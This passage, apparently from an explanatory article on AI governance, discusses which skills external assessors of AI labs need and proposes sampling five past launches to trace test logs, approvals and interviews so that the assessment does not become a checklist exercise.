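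The assessors' skills also matter. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while professional auditors know how to test whether a control works and whether the evidence supports a claim. For example, METR's staff would spot a weak hacking test more quickly than an accountant, but an accountant might be quicker to notice that the minutes approving a launch were dated two days after the launch.

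The best way to keep an assessment from becoming a checklist exercise is to let the assessor follow a few decisions from beginning to end. At the invented company, the assessor might choose five launches from the past year, read every test log and draft summary, and interview the people who ran the tests, the risk officer and the directors. A company could still prepare by keeping awkward conversations off the record, but it would have to do this before every launch because it wouldn't know which five the assessor would choose.
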